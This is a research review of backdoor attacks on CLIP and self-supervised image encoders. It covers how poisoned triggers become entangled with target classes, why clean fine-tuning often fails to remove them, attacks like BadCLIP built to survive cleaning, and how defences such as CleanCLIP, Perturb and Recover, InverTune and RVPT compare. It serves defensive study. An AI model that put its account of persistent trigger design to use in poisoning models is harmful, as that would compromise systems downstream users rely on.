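*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) studies backdoors in image encoders that train without captions or labels. These encoders learn to give similar embeddings to randomly altered versions, or "views", of the same image, and dissimilar embeddings to views of different images. Some attacks use a trigger that survives the alterations, such as a faint change to the image's frequency spectrum, and add it only to images of the target class. Both views of a poisoned image then contain the trigger. The encoder can match them by the trigger as well as by the object, so it comes to treat the trigger as a feature of that class.

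Li and colleagues compared backdoor attacks on training with views to attacks on ordinary supervised training, using three small image datasets with 1% of the training images poisoned. In supervised training, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and the poisoned images formed a cluster well apart from real pictures of the target class. In training with views, the loss fell at about the same pace on both, and the poisoned images overlapped with the real ones. The researchers conclude that the encoder learns the backdoor and the legitimate task together. If so, it could be hard to remove the backdoor without harming performance on the legitimate task.

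The self-supervised loss in CLIP's combined objective might do something similar. It compares each image with an altered copy, and both contain the trigger as long as the alteration leaves the patch recognisable. At a poison rate of 0.05%, about 6% of batches of 128 images contain a triggered image, and 97% of those batches contain only one, so the patch is usually enough to identify the right copy. An encoder that represents the patch strongly, and in the same way after a rotation or a change of colour, will have a lower loss on these images. The image-text loss could then connect this stable feature to "banana".

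This is only a hypothesis, and the analogy with image-only encoders is loose. In the main CLIP attack, the triggered pictures show helicopters and furniture. The self-supervised loss matches a triggered helicopter with its own copy, which does not move the trigger closer to the target class, bananas; only the false captions do that. The label-consistent attack is a better parallel, because most of its poisoned pictures do show the target. If the self-supervised loss made backdoors persistent by merging the trigger with the target class, the gap between the two objectives should have been widest there, but it was 26 percentage points, against 46 for the main attack. This comparison does not support the hypothesis, though it is rough because the learning-rate searches differed a good deal between the two experiments.

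There is better evidence that merged features make a backdoor persistent once they exist. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023)

The paper that introduced Feature Shift Tuning reports that plain fine-tuning failed completely when the poison rate was low. In those models, the features of the backdoor and the target class were highly entangled, so the paper proposes forcing the features to shift during fine-tuning. Entanglement is therefore not unique to training with views.

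Measuring embedding distances would directly test whether the self-supervised loss merges triggered images with real photographs of the target class. If it does, the two should be closer in a combined-objective model than in the contrastive-only model of Bansal and colleagues, where triggered images were far from real photographs of bananas. Verma and colleagues measured only accuracy and ASR, so this question remains open.

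### Why fine-tuning on clean data can leave a backdoor in place

A model whose backdoor has been removed has a low loss on clean examples and a high loss on triggered examples paired with the attacker's output. Plain fine-tuning lowers the clean loss without directly raising the triggered loss. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked both losses during fine-tuning for four attacks. The models often stayed in what the paper calls a "backdoor region", where the clean loss was low but the backdoor still worked. Moving the weights away from their starting values helped remove the backdoor while preserving clean performance.

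*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey, describes a similar finding by the developers of the FT-SAM method. The weights barely changed in size during ordinary fine-tuning, and the developers suspected that training could not escape the local minimum where it began.

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. It also shows that a larger initial learning rate speeds up removal. A neural network's loss does not have this bowl shape, so the proof does not apply to CLIP.

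A simple bowl still shows why removal can be slow. Let $c$ be the curvature of the clean loss in some direction and $\eta$ the learning rate. After $t$ steps of gradient descent, the fraction of the original distance to the minimum that remains is

$$(1-\eta c)^t.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that $\eta c$ is 0.01 in a direction that affects ordinary images and 0.00001 in a direction that affects almost only triggered images. After 1,000 steps, 0.004% of the distance remains in the first direction and 99% in the second. Training five times as long still leaves 95% in the second. Raising the learning rate a hundredfold instead leaves 37% after 1,000 steps, but such a large increase could do a lot of damage elsewhere in a real network.

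A new loss can create a slope in directions where the old one was nearly flat. That would explain why CleanCLIP works on contrastive-only models when the image-text loss alone does not. For a combined-objective model, neither loss is new, so both may be nearly flat in the directions that would remove the backdoor. The results fit this explanation. Under either pretraining objective, when the cleaning losses were ones the model had already trained on, ASR fell only with a considerable drop in accuracy.

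### Cleaning with an additional loss

Verma and colleagues tested this explanation on the combined-objective CC6M model by adding a deep clustering loss, which pretraining had not included. Deep clustering gives each cleaning image one of 1,000 labels, then trains the image encoder and a linear classifier on top of it to predict that label.

They obtained the labels in two ways. In one version, they grouped the images by the model's own embeddings and regrouped them after every pass. In the other, SigLIP, a much more accurate image-text model, assigned each image to an ImageNet class. They call the second version cheating, because clustering normally has no outside help, but they wanted to know the best result the approach could achieve.

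Neither version cleaned the model without a large loss of accuracy. Verma and colleagues conclude that firmer implantation of the backdoor must contribute to CleanCLIP's failure, and that the match between the pretraining and cleaning losses is not the only cause.

The test kept the original image-text and self-supervised losses and added the clustering loss. This is fairer than it may look, because CleanCLIP also keeps the old loss and adds a new one when it cleans a contrastive-only model. The researchers also tried giving the clustering loss up to 50 times the weight of the others, at which point it probably dominated. Still, the two original losses may have kept the encoder close to its pretrained arrangement. The clustering labels also came from the model's own embeddings, so predicting them required distinctions that the model largely made already.

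The SigLIP version is stronger evidence because its labels contain new information. It resembles the supervised fine-tuning that Bansal and colleagues used to remove the same kind of backdoor from a contrastive-only model. But they measured the accuracy of a trained classifier, whereas the clustering test required the model to keep its zero-shot accuracy, and that alone could make the two results differ.

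The test makes it less likely that a repeated loss is the whole problem. A different new loss, or clustering without the original two losses, might still work.

### Shrinking, perturbing and training for longer

If fine-tuning fails because the weights stay too close to where they started, pushing them further away should help. Verma and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, again on the combined-objective model.

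Heavy regularisation penalises large weights during cleaning, which pulls all the weights towards zero. The experiments covered nine penalty strengths with eight learning rates each, and combined the penalty with the image-text loss, the self-supervised loss and both together. No setting removed the backdoor without an unacceptable drop in the model's performance.

Shrink-and-perturb changes the weights once, before cleaning starts:

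$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\theta + p,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks them, and $p$ is random noise. They made 75 altered models with different amounts of shrinkage and noise. From those with an ASR below 15%, they took the most accurate and fine-tuned it with CleanCLIP. This failed too, even though the backdoor was already weak when the cleaning began.

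These failures are evidence against the simplest version of the idea, that any large change to the weights would remove the backdoor. They are weaker evidence against changes in a well-chosen direction. Shrinkage and random noise affect useful features as much as the backdoor, and newer methods, such as the one *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2026) proposes for CLIP, may do better.

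Verma and colleagues report all of these tests only for the combined-objective model. If heavy regularisation would also fail on a contrastive-only model, its failure is evidence that regularisation is a weak method, not that the objective matters. The length of training is also uncertain for clustering and regularisation, since the main text gives 10 passes over the cleaning data and the appendix gives 20.

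Allowing up to 100 passes cut the accuracy loss from about 45% to about 24%. Extra passes should not have helped this much if the cleaning losses provided no further training signal. The backdoor seems slow to remove rather than impossible to remove, so a method's failure after 10 or 20 passes is weak evidence that it cannot work.

The 90% loss with 200,000 cleaning pairs should not count for or against any of the explanations, because it is probably a product of the gap in the learning-rate search. It appears to conflict with the idea that more training steps help. At 128 pairs per batch, 20 passes over the larger set take roughly 31,000 steps, compared with 16,000 in the main experiment and 78,000 in the 100-pass run, so if more steps help, the result should have fallen between the other two.

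Raising the weight of the self-supervised loss did not clearly help either. This could be because the model had already learned all it could from that loss, or because the backdoor was firmly implanted.

### Would a model without a backdoor lose accuracy too?

To test for fragility, one could pretrain a combined-objective model on data without the trigger, fine-tune it in the same way and measure how much accuracy it loses. Verma and colleagues do not report this control, so it is unclear how much of the 45% loss comes from removing the backdoor and how much would have occurred anyway.

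It is reasonable to suspect fragility. Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Antidote* that defences that fine-tune an entire CLIP-like model often lower its clean accuracy, particularly when data is scarce. The cleaning set here had only 100,000 pairs, while the model had trained on six million.

The contrastive-only model may also appear stable partly because it was cleaned at lower learning rates. On CC6M, its cleaning runs used rates of at most 0.00003, while those for the combined-objective model went up to 0.003, a hundred times higher. Verma and colleagues observed that higher rates damaged only the combined-objective model, but they had not tried the contrastive-only model at the rates most likely to harm it. That model did not need higher rates because its backdoor disappeared without them. This suggests that its backdoor was easier to remove, but it remains unknown which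 model is more fragile.

Five times as many fine-tuning passes roughly halved the loss of accuracy, which suggests that fragility is not the main cause. If fine-tuning simply damaged the model more with each pass, the loss should have grown. The model may lose accuracy while fine-tuning removes the backdoor and regain some of it afterwards, or longer training may have allowed a lower and less damaging learning rate.

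The other result comes from the two models that started from the same public checkpoint. Verma and colleagues poisoned both at a learning rate of 0.0000005, which is 2,000 times lower than the rate for training from scratch. Their accuracies stayed within half a point of each other, and their weights probably did not move far apart. Yet cleaning lowered one model's accuracy about twice as much as the other's. Because the models were so similar, this gap seems more likely to come from a difference in the backdoor than from a difference in general fragility.

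### Other differences between the two models

The experiments aimed to vary only the objective, but some other things varied with it.

**Batch size.** In all five comparisons, the contrastive-only model trained on batches of 256 pairs and the combined-objective model on batches of 128. For the same amount of data, the smaller batch gives twice as many weight updates, and Verma and colleagues used the same initial learning rate for both. The smaller batch also makes the matching task easier, because the model has to tell each image's caption from 127 wrong ones instead of 255. More updates might make a backdoor harder to remove, though no experiment here tested that. Cleaning used batches of 128 for every model, which is another way it was closer to the combined-objective models' pretraining.

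The choice of checkpoint may have affected the result. Matching the two models on accuracy meant stopping the combined-objective model short of its peak accuracy. If its checkpoint came from earlier in the run, when the learning rate was still high, its weights may not have settled, which could make it respond more erratically to fine-tuning. But it would also have trained on the poisoned pairs fewer times, which would tend to weaken the backdoor.

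Unequal searches over the learning rates used for cleaning are unlikely to explain the gap, which also appeared on CC3M when both models got the same rates. The gap persisted with a much finer search for the models poisoned from a checkpoint, which covered 69 rates for the contrastive model and 62 distinct rates for the combined one. It also persisted for the label-consistent attack, where the search covered 44 rates for the contrastive model and 71 for the combined one.

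**Random variation.** Each setting had only one pretrained model, so the size of any single gap is uncertain, but the combined objective did worse in all five comparisons. If the objective made no difference and each result were a coin toss, this would happen about 3% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the direction of the effect. The five comparisons can't rule out batch size as the cause, however, because it differed in all of them.

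The batch size and the missing unpoisoned control are the most serious of these gaps. Neither would be hard to fill at this scale, and any experiment meant to settle the question should address both.

### Is it the self-supervised loss or a "stronger" objective?

The claims about these results have varied in breadth. The workshop abstract of *Effective Backdoor Mitigation Depends on the Pre-training Objective* said only that cleaning was ineffective after a change to a better objective. A December 2023 preprint claimed more broadly that stronger objectives correlate with backdoors that are harder to remove, and suggested that models trained with simpler objectives are easier to clean. In their 2025 abstract, Verma and colleagues keep the claim of a correlation and define "stronger" as having higher zero-shot accuracy.

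Two objectives are too few to establish such a correlation. The models also had nearly equal accuracy before cleaning, so a difference in accuracy cannot explain why one was harder to clean. The cause must be something else about the combined objective or one of the other differences in training.

It should be possible to separate the effect of the objective from the effect of accuracy. *Improved Baselines for Vision-Language Pre-Training* (Fini, 2023) found that well-known training techniques can improve plain CLIP by up to a relative 25% on zero-shot tasks. Altering the images and captions during training was enough to match most of the improvement that earlier work had credited to new objectives. A developer could therefore train a more accurate CLIP model without any self-supervised loss. If backdoors in that model were still easy to remove, higher accuracy would not explain why backdoors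 persist in models trained with such a loss.

A change in the training data could also explain the same finding. Adding the self-supervised loss means the encoder also trains on an altered copy of every image and caption. Those copies could make its response to the trigger more robust regardless of the loss. Verma and colleagues do not report a contrastive-only model trained on altered images, so their results cannot separate the effect of the loss from that of the copies.

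## Do other removal methods give the same answer?

Verma and colleagues mainly used CleanCLIP and variations on it to measure how hard backdoors are to remove. The difference they found could come from the backdoors in combined-objective models, or from CleanCLIP, which repeats a self-supervised loss that those models had already trained on. Testing a removal method that works differently would help to separate these explanations. If it cleaned both kinds of model equally easily, the pretraining objective would matter only to developers who rely on CleanCLIP.

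Three newer methods for CLIP work differently. Perturb and Recover pushes the encoders away from their poisoned state. InverTune reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it. RVPT leaves the existing weights unchanged and adds a small number of new parameters. In the papers that introduced them, all three methods achieve much lower attack success rates (ASR) than CleanCLIP, but the main experiments use models pretrained only to match images with text, without an added self-supervised loss. The effect of the combined objective on these three methods remains untested.

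### Perturb and Recover

Singh and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the poisoned model and fine-tune a second copy on clean image-caption pairs. One part of the loss pushes the second copy's embeddings away from those of the frozen copy. The other part is CLIP's ordinary image-text loss, which restores accuracy.

Write $I_j$ for the current embedding of the j-th image in a batch of N, and $I_j^P$ for the embedding that the frozen poisoned model gives the same image. The average squared distance between them is

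$$S_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert I_j - I_j^P\rVert^2 = 2-\frac{2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\langle I_j, I_j^P\rangle .$$

$S_{\text{text}}$ is the same quantity for the captions. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{1}[S_{\text{image}}\le\tau]\,S_{\text{image}} + \mathbb{1}[S_{\text{text}}\le\tau]\,S_{\text{text}}\big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. While the distance is below the threshold τ, training increases it. Above the threshold that term disappears and only the image-text loss remains. If the model drifts back towards its poisoned state, the term switches on again.

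Singh and colleagues set τ to 2.15, which corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about −0.08. The embedding of a typical clean image therefore has to rotate slightly more than 90 degrees from its original direction. The model can still classify images zero-shot because that depends only on how image embeddings compare with caption embeddings, and the image and text encoders can shift together.

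However, the loss does not guarantee that the backdoor disappears. If both encoders reversed the sign of every embedding, each embedding would move as far as possible, but every similarity between an image and a caption would stay the same, including the one between the trigger and "banana". In practice, this does not seem to happen. The image-text loss rises sharply at first, which would not happen if the two encoders' embeddings moved together, and ASR falls as the distance grows.

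For the main experiments, Singh and colleagues poisoned OpenAI's public CLIP models by fine-tuning them on 400,000 pairs, 2,000 of which carried a trigger. They cleaned each model with ten passes over 250,000 other pairs from CC3M. The table gives their results for the ResNet-50 model. Accuracy was about 57% before cleaning and 53–54% after cleaning with either method. The two methods have similar accuracy because Singh and colleagues chose τ to match CleanCLIP's accuracy on one of the triggers.

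| Trigger | ASR, poisoned | ASR after CleanCLIP | ASR after Perturb and Recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of noise (BadNet) | 99.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| Patch of coloured stripes | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Noise over the whole image (Blended) | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Faint stripes over the whole image | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% |
| Faint triangles over the whole image | 85.7% | 48.7% | 10.3% |
| The word "Watermarked" | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% |
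| Slight warping (WaNet) | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Perturb and Recover did at least as well as CleanCLIP on every trigger. By Verma and colleagues' 5% standard, however, it cleaned the model in only three of the seven cases, with a 6% to 7% loss in accuracy. Raising τ lowers ASR further but also reduces accuracy somewhat. A higher τ completely removed the striped-patch backdoor on the ResNet-50, but on a ViT, raising τ from 2.15 to 2.3 only reduced ASR from 50.1% to 40.6%.

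Singh and colleagues also ran a control that Verma and colleagues do not report. They applied the method to a CLIP model with no planted backdoor, and its accuracy fell from 59.6% to 54.3%, a relative loss of 9%. The poisoned models lost no more than that. So the procedure itself seems to cause the accuracy loss in their experiments, whether or not the model has a backdoor. The same control on a combined-objective model would be very useful, because the large accuracy loss when removing its backdoor could come from general fragility.

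The method also depends less on having trustworthy cleaning data. When Singh and colleagues left 50 triggered images among the 250,000 clean ones, ASR still fell from 95.6% to 10.7%. At a quarter of that contamination rate, CleanCLIP left an ASR of 30–50% in the contrastive-only models of Verma and colleagues, although the trigger and the starting model were different. Cleaning with 500,000 computer-generated images with captions reduced the ASR of the striped patch on the ViT to 3.7%, but accuracy dropped from 59.8% to 48.0%.

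### Do CleanCLIP's augmentations suit only some triggers?

CleanCLIP's self-supervised loss trains the encoder to match an image with a distorted copy. Singh and colleagues argue that this removes a backdoor only when the distortions resemble the trigger. They suggest that random noise resembles the effect of strong distortions, whereas stripes or lettering remain recognisable after distortion.

The best evidence comes from a test that added stripes to CleanCLIP's set of distortions. The ASR of the faint-stripes backdoor then fell to 0.1%, compared with 61.8% under the usual distortions, but that of the "Watermarked" backdoor fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%. Training on a pattern evidently helps against that pattern but does little against others, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't know which pattern to add.

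They also varied the weight of the self-supervised loss. For the striped patch, ASR stayed roughly constant even at weights high enough to reduce accuracy. A higher learning rate reduced ASR from 89.1% to 16.8%, but accuracy also fell, from 55.5% to 49.8%. Singh and colleagues conclude that CleanCLIP can remove a backdoor only by damaging the model. This fits the striped patch but is too strong as a general claim, since Verma and colleagues removed a noise-patch backdoor from contrastive-only models without any loss of accuracy.

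The encoder matters too. After CleanCLIP with the same distortions, the faint-stripes backdoor had an ASR of 61.8% on the ResNet-50 but only 15.2% on the ViT. So the match between distortion and trigger is probably only part of the explanation.

If the argument is right, showing a combined-objective model more distorted copies during cleaning may achieve little, because it learned its backdoor while already training on such copies. By the same argument, Perturb and Recover might narrow the gap between the objectives, since it uses only light noise and small cut-outs, and its main term doesn't depend on either. However, shrinking and randomly perturbing the weights had failed on a combined-objective model, which is a reason for caution about any method that works by pushing a model away from its starting point.

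The original comparison may also depend on the choice of trigger. Verma and colleagues used only noisy patches, and CleanCLIP removes backdoors with that kind of trigger fairly well from contrastive-only models. With a striped patch, CleanCLIP might do badly under both objectives, and the advantage of the contrastive-only model could shrink or disappear.

### Reconstructing the trigger

*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, NDSS security symposium, 2026) is a defence that first identifies the target class, which is the class the attacker wanted the model to predict. It searches for a single pattern that makes the model misclassify almost any image, without specifying which wrong class the model should predict. Because a backdoor makes the target class easy to trigger, the search tends to find a pattern that produces it. InverTune then compares how often the model predicts each class with and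 without the pattern, and takes the class with the largest increase as the target. In one model whose target was "mushroom", predictions of "mushroom" rose by 97 percentage points. The next largest increase, for the closely related class "agaric", was 2 points.

InverTune then reconstructs a trigger for that class. It adjusts a small pattern until pasting it onto clean images makes the model match them with the target's caption, while changing the images as little as possible. The reconstructed trigger does not have to look like the real one as long as it has the same effect.

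Finally, InverTune compares the network's internal activity on clean images and on copies with the reconstructed trigger. It selects the layers where the two differ most and the group of neurons in those layers that react most strongly. It then fine-tunes only those neurons so that they respond the same way to both versions of an image. A second loss term keeps the similarities between clean images and captions close to their previous values.

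The procedure uses 50,000 ImageNet images and takes about two hours on a single consumer graphics card. The final fine-tuning needs only one batch of 64 images. Across six attacks on a ResNet-50 CLIP model, Sun and colleagues report an ImageNet ASR of about 1% or less. The model lost 4% to 9% of its accuracy in five of the six cases and gained some in the sixth. A model without a backdoor lost only about 1%, much less than with Perturb and Recover.

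The method depends on finding the attacker's target or one close to it. When Sun and colleagues deliberately used "agaric" in place of "mushroom", the ASR still fell to 0.97%, but it was 57.56% with "cardigan" and 78.88% with "bee". They search among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a backdoor whose target is unlike any of these might survive.

InverTune may also benefit from a property of contrastive-only models. Bansal and colleagues found that triggered images were far from real photographs of the target class, and Sun and colleagues found that at most 0.1% of triggered images lay closest to that class. The neurons that respond to the trigger may therefore be fairly easy to isolate. One hypothesis about the combined objective is that the self-supervised loss merges the trigger with ordinary visual features. If so, changing those neurons could do more damage. Sun and colleagues mention SLIP,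 which trains with both kinds of loss, as related work but do not test it.

### Adding parameters to a frozen model

*Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes RVPT, a method for ViT encoders that leaves the model's existing weights unchanged. From the fourth layer onwards, RVPT adds 50 vectors to each layer's sequence of image patches and trains only those vectors, which amount to 0.27% of CLIP's parameters.

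The training loss again has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{FR}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on labelled images. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{FR}}$ is the cosine similarity between the features with the extra vectors and the original features, averaged over the later layers. Minimising it pushes the features away from the originals, while the classification loss keeps what helps tell the classes apart. The trigger doesn't help classify clean images, so the response to it should fade. The weight α is 2 in most of the experiments.

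This resembles Perturb and Recover, but uses class labels instead of captions. RVPT needs 16 labelled images per class, or 16,000 for ImageNet. The repelling term is essential, because when Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of extra vectors without it, the strongest attack still had an ASR of 96.66%.

RVPT reduced ASR from 99.83%, the rate without any defence, to 2.76%. The headline result, a fall from 89.70% to 2.76%, instead compares RVPT with CleanCLIP. ImageNet accuracy rose slightly, from 61.33% to 61.81%.

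That accuracy overstates how well CLIP's general abilities survive, because RVPT had trained on ImageNet labels. Accuracy fell from 30.80% to 16.84% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because ImageNet classifiers get them wrong. It fell from 65.49% to 57.37% on ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as paintings and cartoons. A developer who wants a classifier for one known task loses little accuracy, but one who wants to keep CLIP's general abilities could lose nearly half of its accuracy on difficult images.

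Zhang and colleagues think CLIP is prone to backdoors because its embeddings shift too much when an image changes slightly. They measure the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and an altered copy, and find it much lower in CLIP's deeper layers than in a classifier trained only on ImageNet. The self-supervised loss in the combined objective rewards this similarity, so models trained with that objective may well score higher and, by this reasoning, should resist backdoors better. These models did have a slightly lower ASR before cleaning, but their backdoors were harder to remove, which suggests that resistance to small image changes doesn't reliably predict how persistent a backdoor will be.

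### The pretraining objectives tested

The next table compares the three methods on BadCLIP, a particularly persistent attack. Singh and colleagues cleaned a poisoned model that the attack's developers released, while the other two groups poisoned their own models, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Method | Clean data | Accuracy before and after | ASR before and after | Backdoored models in the main experiments |
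|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb and Recover | 250,000 image-caption pairs | 58.6% → 53.4% | 98.8% → 30.4% | OpenAI CLIP; also SigLIP and one small model trained from scratch |
| InverTune | 50,000 images | 58.3% → 55.3% | 98.4% → 0.5% | OpenAI CLIP |
| RVPT | 16 labelled images per class | 61.3% → 61.8% | 99.8% → 2.8% | OpenAI CLIP |

SigLIP is the only model with a different pretraining objective. It is trained to classify each image-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch, whereas CLIP is trained to pick the right caption from the whole batch. Both objectives compare images only with text.

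On SigLIP, Perturb and Recover reduced the ASR of the "Watermarked" trigger from 99.4% to 30.9% and that of the striped patch from 99.8% to 36.6%. CleanCLIP reduced them only to 87.6% and 56.8%. Perturb and Recover gave similar results on CLIP with a ViT encoder, at 37.3% and 50.1%. These results don't suggest that SigLIP's loss makes backdoors much harder to remove, but Singh and colleagues did not tune τ for SigLIP. They also describe a single poisoning procedure for all their models, which uses CLIP's loss. If they used it for SigLIP, the backdoor formed under CLIP's loss and only the earlier pretraining differed.

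The model trained from scratch is closer to Verma and colleagues' set-up. Perturb and Recover removed its Blended backdoor, lowering ASR from 91.3% to 0.0%, and accuracy rose slightly. But accuracy was only about 6%, so it had little room to fall.

None of these experiments tests a model trained with the combined objective. InverTune and RVPT might remove a backdoor from such a model as easily as from CLIP, or they might fail as CleanCLIP did.

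### Triggers that survive clean fine-tuning

An attacker's choice of trigger can also make a backdoor harder to remove. BadCLIP (Liang et al., 2024) optimises the trigger against the model itself instead of using a fixed pattern, and is designed to keep the poisoned model's weights close to the original ones. This requires access to the model, so it is a more realistic threat to someone who downloads a checkpoint than to someone who pretrains from scratch on web data.

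The choice of attack can greatly affect persistence. Zhang and colleagues applied CleanCLIP to several backdoored versions of the same OpenAI model. It left an ASR of 0.25% for Blended, 11.10% for WaNet, 23.79% for BadNet and 89.70% for BadCLIP. The pretraining was identical in all four cases, so the difference must come from the attack. A pretraining objective that makes simple backdoors easy to remove may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who prepares for clean fine-tuning.

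Reported figures for BadCLIP also vary widely between research groups. On the same type of ViT, Singh and colleagues found that CleanCLIP left an ASR of 19.6%, while Sun and colleagues reported 79.36% and Zhang and colleagues 89.70%. Singh and colleagues had tuned CleanCLIP's settings more carefully. On a ResNet-50, their settings left an ASR of 40.1%, while those of BadCLIP's developers left 89.6% at almost the same accuracy.

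Perturb and Recover shows the same problem. Its developers report that it reduced BadCLIP's ASR on the ViT to 18.2%, but Sun and colleagues measured 76.37%. Sun and colleagues had cut the starting learning rate to a tenth of its original value after finding that the original settings did not reproduce the published performance on their larger cleaning set. The two groups had also poisoned their models differently. A comparison between pretraining objectives would be just as sensitive to these choices, so it needs the same attack and an equally careful search for settings for each objective.

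### When a low ASR does not mean removal

ASR measures whether the trigger works now, not how much of the backdoor remains in the model. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether backdoors could be brought back after removal. They took image classifiers that standard defences had cleaned to a very low ASR and retrained them for five passes over 1,000 images. Some of these images carried the trigger, but fewer than 1% of the number used in the original attack. For a typical model in the study, with a 5% poison rate on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, that is fewer than 25 triggered images.

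The backdoor quickly returned in models cleaned by each of the standard defences after retraining that included a few triggered images. ASR recovered to an average of about 82% after a pruning method and 85% after Feature Shift Tuning, two of the best defences. Classifiers that had never had a backdoor kept a low ASR after the same retraining, so the triggered images weren't enough to create a backdoor from nothing. The cleaned models must therefore have retained part of the old one.

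One treatment kept ASR low even after retraining. Min and colleagues cleaned a model by training it on images with the real trigger and the correct labels. This isn't a practical defence, because it requires knowing the trigger, but it shows that more thorough removal is possible. They found that it had moved the model further from its poisoned state, along the path in weight space between the poisoned and cleaned models. The other defences had lowered ASR without moving the model as far, so a little retraining could move it back.

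Those experiments used supervised classifiers and much higher poison rates than the CLIP studies, so the percentages may not carry over to CLIP. Their distinction still applies to the three CLIP methods. InverTune is the closest to the treatment whose effect lasted, because it trains on a reconstructed trigger. Perturb and Recover moves the model a long way, but measures that distance by the embeddings of clean images. RVPT leaves the poisoned weights unchanged, so removing the added vectors restores the backdoor.

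Singh and colleagues poisoned a cleaned model a second time, which raised its ASR back to 98.0%. Cleaning it again lowered the ASR to 0.1%. The method can therefore be repeated, but it lowers accuracy by about five points each time. The study did not compare how quickly the cleaned model and a never-poisoned model learn the backdoor, a comparison that would reveal any remnant of it.

A backdoor can also look weaker on one task than on another. After Perturb and Recover, a ViT with the faint-triangles backdoor had an ASR of 15.9% in ImageNet classification. When the model had to find captions for COCO photographs, the target appeared among the top five results for 91.5% of triggered images. Appearing in the top five is easier than coming first, but a developer who had tested only classification would have badly underestimated the risk.

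Removal cost has the same limitation because it depends on attack success rate. The test with five poisoned pairs suggests that Verma and colleagues' contrastive-only models may be easier to clean than combined-objective models but still relearn the backdoor from a handful of examples.

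## Do image encoders trained with other objectives hold backdoors differently?

Many image encoders are trained without captions. They learn from class labels, from altered copies of the same image, from puzzles such as guessing which way up a picture should be, or from filling in missing parts. Researchers have attacked all four kinds. The objective strongly affects whether a given attack implants a backdoor, but few studies then try to remove it. Those that do suggest that a backdoor is harder to remove from an encoder trained on altered copies of images than from one trained on labels. This agrees with the CLIP result, where adding a loss based on altered copies made removal harder.

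### How a trigger can lower each loss

In supervised classification, the loss for an image $x$ with label $y$ is $-\log p(y\mid x)$, where $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to that label. An attacker usually pastes the trigger onto pictures of many classes and relabels them all as the target class, so the trigger predicts the false label just as it predicts the false captions in CLIP.

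Contrastive learning on images alone uses no labels that an attacker could change. SimCLR, a common method, makes two altered copies of each image and minimises $-\log p(\text{other copy}\mid x)$, where $p$ is the probability of picking the matching copy out of a batch. MoCo v2 does much the same but compares against a stored queue of images. BYOL drops the comparison with other images and predicts the embedding of one copy from the other. Attackers add the trigger only to images of the target class, so that the encoder uses the trigger to match copies and learns it as a feature of that class.

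Older "pretext" tasks train the encoder to predict how an image was altered. RotNet rotates an image and minimises $-\log p(\text{angle}\mid\text{rotated image})$, and Jigsaw does the same for the arrangement of shuffled tiles. If a patch always has the same orientation before rotation, its orientation afterwards reveals the angle, so RotNet training somewhat favours detecting the patch. But neither loss compares one image with another, and predicting the alteration does little to make the encoder associate the patch with a class.

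Masked image modelling hides random squares of an image and trains the model to reconstruct them, for example by minimising the squared difference between predicted and real pixels. A trigger that appears on only one class can help the model predict the surrounding pixels, but the masking often hides a small trigger.

### Which methods learn a patch?

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues compared six methods of pretraining without labels in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021). They pasted a 50-by-50-pixel patch at random positions on about 650 images, half of one class in a 100-class subset of ImageNet, for a poison rate of 0.5%. After pretraining, they trained a classifier using clean labels for 1% of the images.

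They counted false positives, meaning triggered test images from other classes that the classifier assigned to the target class. The test set has 5,000 images, so 50 false positives correspond to an attack success rate (ASR) of about 1%. The table gives averages over ten pairs of target class and trigger. MSF is a variant of BYOL that also pulls each image towards its nearest neighbours, and MAE is a masked autoencoder.

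| Method | Task | Clean accuracy | False positives, unpoisoned model | False positives, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | Match altered copies | 50.1% | 23 | 461 |
| BYOL | Match altered copies | 61.6% | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | Match copies and neighbours | 60.1% | 13 | 830 |
| Jigsaw | Reorder tiles | 20.2% | 47 | 58 |
| RotNet | Guess the rotation | 20.3% | 49 | 63 |
| MAE | Fill in hidden squares | 64.6% | 13 | 82 |

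The three methods that match altered copies of an image were far more susceptible than the others. This comparison measures how easily a backdoor is implanted. It used the same images and poison for each method, but other factors varied. The Jigsaw and RotNet encoders were much less accurate, and an encoder that barely recognises a Rottweiler may be unable to link a trigger to Rottweilers. Training the classifier on 10% of the labels raised their accuracy to 35% and 41% without producing more false positives. This is only weak evidence against low accuracy as the explanation, because the encoders themselves had not improved.

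RotNet also seems to have learned something about the trigger. With the larger set of labels, the poisoned RotNet model classified 26.6% of triggered images correctly, compared with 34.6% for an unpoisoned one. The patch disrupted its predictions without steering them towards the target. One would expect this if the encoder had used the patch to work out the rotation, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

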